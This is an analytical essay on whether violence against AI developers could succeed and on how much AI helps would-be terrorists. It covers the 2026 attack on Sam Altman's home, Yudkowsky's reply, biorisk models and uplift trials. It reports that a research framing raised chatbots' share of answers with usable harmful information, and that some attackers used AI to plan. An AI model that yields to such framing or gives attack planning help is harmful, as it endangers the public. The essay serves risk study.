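Abrahms classes businesses as civilian targets, so attacks on a chip company would count as terrorism in his data. But he would count a group that wrecked a dozen businesses and won no concessions as a failure, and such a failure is almost no evidence about whether sabotage can halt production. Branwen's conclusion therefore depends on whichever of his reasons are sound without Abrahms's findings.

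The low cost of protection and the industry's ability to rebuild are matters of engineering and economics. An early reader of the essay added that losing a factory might bankrupt its owner, but investors will pay for another as long as they expect a profit. These are one essayist's judgments from 2012, not findings from a study of attacks.

A delay of a few years also meant little to people who thought brain emulation was decades away. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon might value it more. But the delay would help only if somebody used it to make AI safer or to stop the rebuilding, and only governments could stop the rebuilding for good. A saboteur who wants a lasting halt therefore needs a political decision from a government and public he has just attacked, so Abrahms's evidence applies again.

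The argument from dysfunction applies in part to sabotage. Bad management and infighting stop people from breaking things, while refusing compromise and hiding one's identity are handicaps only in a negotiation. The stories about fax machines and the record of the radical environmentalists are therefore better evidence that sabotage would fail than the seven puzzles taken as a whole.

Branwen's claim that the cause has nothing to offer recruits is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay. If people join terrorist groups for company, the cause does not need to offer them anything, and a group opposed to computer chips could provide company as well as any other. He also doubted that many people would fear AI before it had done visible harm, but hundreds of computer scientists, Nobel laureates and others have since signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear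 war.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), a federal complaint describes his writings about the danger of AI and "our impending extinction." Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

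The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Courthouse News reports that Moreno-Gama also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, his lawyer accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case. She says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. On July 8, the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

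The case fits Abrahms's theory of motives badly because no organization has emerged, though Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. This is closer to Kydd and Walter's idea that an attack makes a message credible than to a search for friends. But if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the statement may not reveal much about any strategy.

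Other incidents have been smaller. In the week of the attack, someone fired shots into the house of a local councilman who supported a data center, though it was unclear whether AI was the motive. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Vandals also hit a nearby AI company's building. One slogan was "burn the data centers." *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials in the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings there.

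So far, violence against AI looks much like the petty arson and vandalism that Branwen described among environmentalists. Wilkins reports that by mid-August, opposition in general threatened about $130 billion of investment in American data centers. That figure reflects protest and local resistance of every kind, so it isn't evidence that violence works.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants a treaty that would allow the specialized chips used for large AI systems to operate only in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. States would enforce it, as a last resort by destroying an illegal data center with a conventional airstrike. Yudkowsky distinguishes this force from violence by individuals because people can learn what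 the law forbids and so avoid its force, whereas nobody can predict and avoid the violence of individuals.

Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction even if someone were willing to commit it. A ban on superhuman AI has to hold everywhere, because such a system could kill people on the other side of the planet. A company that loses an executive appoints another, and if the company closes, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought. Blocking one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death a little, not save 5 percent of humanity. He asks his critics whether anyone who read a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company would conclude that superintelligence would never arrive.

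This argument is stronger than one based on terrorism's success rate because it applies to sabotage as well as coercion. But it depends on his premise that a single remaining developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that keeping a data center out of a state may hold down its electricity prices, so the argument does not show that local opposition is pointless for people with local complaints.

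Yudkowsky also thinks violence damages the cause. He notes that supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent, and says they would not do this if they expected violence to hurt their own side. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the attack, lists many more ways violence could backfire. For example, Chinese officials might refuse to deal with a movement associated with violence, AI companies might end outside audits, and frightened executives might hurry rather than slow down. These outcomes are plausible, but the essay offers no data for them.

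A commenter on that essay asked why it assumed that attackers would target researchers rather than infrastructure, though Branwen had already considered attacks on infrastructure. The commenter also doubted that a violent faction would do the wider movement much harm, arguing that radical environmentalists have had little effect on mainstream climate activism. Another opponent of AI development disagrees about the environmentalists, arguing that a few attacks on property were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and make the whole movement look more extreme than it is.

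### What about violence on a larger scale?

Yudkowsky compared violence against AI developers to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A LessWrong contributor complained that replies like this deal only with lone attackers. The contributor had a friend who said that if he believed superintelligence was possible, he would want to kill everyone working on it. The comparison would not persuade this friend, because killing researchers could conceivably slow research, while killing puppies has nothing to do with cancer. He would then ask about an organized campaign.

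The contributor argues that a campaign large enough to matter would need thousands of people willing to commit murder, all of whom would have to keep the plan secret. An international ban would also take enormous coordination, but its supporters can work in the open and build up to it through smaller laws. The contributor isn't sure that a ban is the right goal, and argues only that it is easier to achieve than effective violence.

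One of Abrahms's cases supports this answer, although the answer does not depend on how often terrorism has achieved its political goals. The Red Brigades collapsed soon after Italy gave members a reason to inform on each other.

### Doubts about the statistics

Yudkowsky briefly appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially in countries with functioning police. Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of campaigns is the best-known source for this claim, but it covers attempts to change a regime or gain independence. Nobody knows how well its findings apply to a campaign for a single law.

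Some commenters doubted the claim itself. One pointed to the American and Russian revolutions and argued that violent movements that win rewrite the history of how they won. The commenter also noted that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, later held desirable university posts. Others replied that Russia in 1917 hardly had functioning police, and that a former bomber's good career does not mean his group achieved its aims. Both replies seem right, though the concern that winners rewrite history is harder to dismiss.

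Another commenter had reviewed the research on protests, which he considered closer to the Altman attack than uprisings are. He was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones do not, but only 40 percent confident that violence backfires. One of his sources, a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021), pooled laboratory experiments in which participants read news articles about real or invented protests. The researchers then measured how favorably participants viewed the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Violent protest changed it by −0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so there was no detectable effect in either direction.

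That result allows for at most a very small gain from violence, but it doesn't support confident predictions of a backlash either. The experiments concerned protests, and an attempt to burn down someone's home may well repel people more. A critic objected that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, which no experiment with news articles could capture. He added that academics are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. He may be right about publication bias, but a suspicion that evidence is missing doesn't show that violence helps.

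### Wrong whether or not it works

Some writers think effectiveness is not the main issue. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz condemns the attacks on Altman without exception, calling such violence immoral and illegal as well as useless. The contributor who raised the question of large-scale violence also considers it immoral, but complains that such absolute language won't persuade a reader who believes violence could save humanity.

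Other readers had the opposite complaint about Yudkowsky. They took his long argument that terrorism would fail to mean that he would approve of it if it worked. He denied this and referred them to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people are prone to convince themselves that a terrible act serves the common good, and that they should keep to moral rules even when an exception seems justified. This is close to the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse. It also applies to someone who believes he has found the one attack that would succeed, a case the statistics cannot cover.

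## What the thesis implies for harm done with AI's help

Abrahms's thesis also bears on uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift matters a great deal if terrorists kill few people because they lack the ability to kill more, but much less if they have little wish to.

### Why better tools might change little

Branwen argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* (2009) that killing is not what terrorists care about most. Only 35 percent of the more than 19,000 attacks in one database injured anybody. As many people die on American roads in 29 days as died on September 11. Yet individuals with no organization, little money and hardly any preparation have sometimes killed dozens of people in a day. Deadlier methods have long been available, and nearly all terrorist groups have ignored them. Branwen argues that stupidity might explain this in one group, but not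 in all groups for centuries. His own explanation is that elaborate plots are fun to discuss with friends, while the most effective methods would require discipline and long separation.

If he is right, an AI system that suggests a deadlier method only adds to the methods terrorists already neglect. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke also warn against assuming that a new technology will transform terrorism just because it makes new destructive tactics possible. Past alarms give this caution some support. Senior public figures and political scientists once predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, according to a University of Maryland paper, but the attack didn't happen.

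Abrahms's 2006 result adds no support to Branwen's argument, because he counted the concessions terrorists won, not the casualties they caused. The argument has to rest on the evidence that terrorists are incompetent and on the solidarity motive, the idea that members of terrorist groups mainly want each other's company.

Those two supports have different implications for AI misuse. If terrorists don't want to kill many people, better tools should change little. But if they are trying to and failing through incompetence, AI might supply the skill they lack. Casualty figures can't show which explanation is right. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that only 25 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11 percent in the United States killed anyone. He reads this as a sign of poor planning if most attackers meant to kill, but many may not have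 meant to.

Branwen also compares the typical terrorist attack with a list of the deadliest mass murderers, which is lopsided because the list leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Some of the killers on the list were themselves terrorists, including Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that wanted mass death but lacked the skill to cause it. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the group turned to violence after doing badly in elections, and opened a weapons laboratory in 1990. It began with biological weapons. The first it released was harmless because the production methods were crude, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 it released another over a neighborhood, where some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no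 people were hurt.

The chemical program was more successful. On March 20, 1995, members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of Aum Shinrikyo that drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that biological work takes a hands-on feel, while a properly trained chemist can follow known steps. Money was not the obstacle, since Righetti puts the group's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the group.

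In this case, a lack of ability held the terrorists back. The case also limits what we can infer from the solidarity motive, because people who join a group for company can still build weapons for a leader who wants mass death.

Aum was very unusual. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread airborne biological weapons. That rarity is only slightly reassuring, because one success could kill more people than decades of ordinary terrorism. Branwen himself calls true fanatics frightening and thinks even a few can be highly effective.

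AI might also make the group unnecessary. Aum needed scientists, and a lone attacker usually has none. If an AI system could guide one person through the work, infighting and the need to recruit would no longer help prevent attacks. Righetti notes that al-Qaida and Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person, and that an infectious weapon could kill a group's own people. Someone acting alone has fewer people to protect, so that risk might not restrain them.

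The thesis doesn't cover criminals or states. A criminal who wants money doesn't need to change policy, and a state can pay specialists to work for years without relying on social ties to keep them together.

### Rare intent and multiplied risk

An invented example shows how far the rarity of intent limits the risk of catastrophe. Suppose 500 people a year wish to cause a catastrophe, 1 in 100 of them tries, and 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds. Now suppose AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, and then that the better odds lead five times as many people to try.

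| Invented scenario | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 (one in 200 years) |
| Success ten times as likely | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |
| Five times as many attempts as well | 25 | 1 in 100 | 0.25 (one in 4 years) |

If only 50 people had the wish, every expected figure would be a tenth as large, but AI would still multiply the risk by 50, because that factor doesn't depend on how many people have the wish. Branwen's argument bears most on the last row, because if difficulty never deterred anyone, making attacks easier should not produce more attempts.

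Righetti built a model of this kind with real estimates. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He cites Branwen among the sources for the view that few terrorists would want to start one. He assumes that each year 0.3 per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million other people. For these rates, he drew on the few known attempts to obtain biological weapons and on comparisons with other rare crimes, such as plots to kill American presidents.

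These are the least certain numbers in the model, partly because many attempts never become public. For one poison, Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

He then imagines AI systems that enable another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and also help with planning. The number of people able to carry out an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. His 90 percent ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The median estimates of 11 outside reviewers were 0.1 percent without the AI and 0.6 percent with it.

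The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most newcomers are less expert, and Righetti thinks less expert people are less likely to try. He doubles their rate of attempts in the AI scenario, but it stays well below that of the biologists. The invented example assumed everyone was equally inclined to attack, but when AI mainly helps people who are less inclined, the rarity of intent does reduce the multiplier somewhat.

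*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a larger survey, reached a similar result. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. All these figures are judgments about an event that has never happened, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

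### What uplift trials have found

Trials can measure ability directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the leading AI models as well, with some safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

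This is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is far below the tenfold increase in the invented example. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and participants did not have to obtain their own materials or build a laboratory.

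Work on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, and the models alone often did better still. Nearly 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

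Physical skill therefore seems to have been the main remaining barrier in 2025, but that barrier may have weakened since. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

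None of these trials measures intent. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were Boston-area people who came to a laboratory for hourly pay. Someone who wants to kill might work harder than they did or, without pay, might give up in the first week.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to examine what the laboratory trial implies for the wider risk. The median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish. After respondents learned the real figure, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

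The researchers also asked the forecasters to suppose that in a later trial, 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The median risk estimate then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Since the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only about double the risk, they must expect other obstacles to limit its effect. A lack of willing attackers may be one of them, but the forecast also counts outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, which don't require any intent to kill.

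### How AI companies treat intent

AI companies mostly test what their models can do, without accounting for the number of likely attackers. Their safety policies typically commit them to adding certain safeguards if a model's abilities cross a certain threshold. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. He proposes that they specify in advance an attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time, but he does not include motive.

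Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, compared how much the company's new model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for making a biological weapon. Reflection wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning how much its model would add to the existing danger. Participants did no laboratory work, and the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

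Leaving out intent makes sense for that purpose. The same would-be attackers exist whichever model they use, so their number largely cancels out of the comparison. But a government cannot use the comparison to estimate how likely an attack is, and it would leave out any effect the model had on people's willingness to try.

The argument from rare intent is even less relevant to states. James Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Abrahms's work on terrorists gives no reason to think that such programs lack motivation.

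### Attackers who used chatbots

By July 2026, the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), the cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes two of the attackers. In January 2025, a 37-year-old man consulted ChatGPT before setting off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at his school.

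These cases show that some people with violent intent turn to AI, but not that AI made the attacks possible or deadlier, since nobody knows what the attackers would have done without it. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the researcher Rueben Dass predicts more attacks that involve AI, but not many more attacks overall. He also says that chatbots now give lone attackers some of the support that organizers in conflict zones used to give them over social media. Another researcher, Emily Klein, sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she warns that a chatbot can validate a person's grievances and encourage existing beliefs. If so, AI could affect people's intent to attack as well as their ability.

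The safeguards are uneven. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases, and that 32 percent of the answers contained usable information. The share rose to 42 percent when the researchers claimed the requests were for research. The test measured what the models would reveal, and much of that information is available elsewhere online.

European attacks remain mostly simple, as Branwen would expect. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, and finds that lone actors or small self-formed cells using fairly simple methods were behind most attacks and plots. But the role of lone actors also weakens the reassuring view, because Abrahms's theory of motives largely leaves them out.

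The most surprising evidence comes from an organized group, the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions used AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and review operations. The factions trained selected commanders and set up dedicated units for the purpose. The group was investing in combat effectiveness, the damage it could inflict, so it seems to have cared about more than company. The interviews cannot show how many more people it killed as a result.
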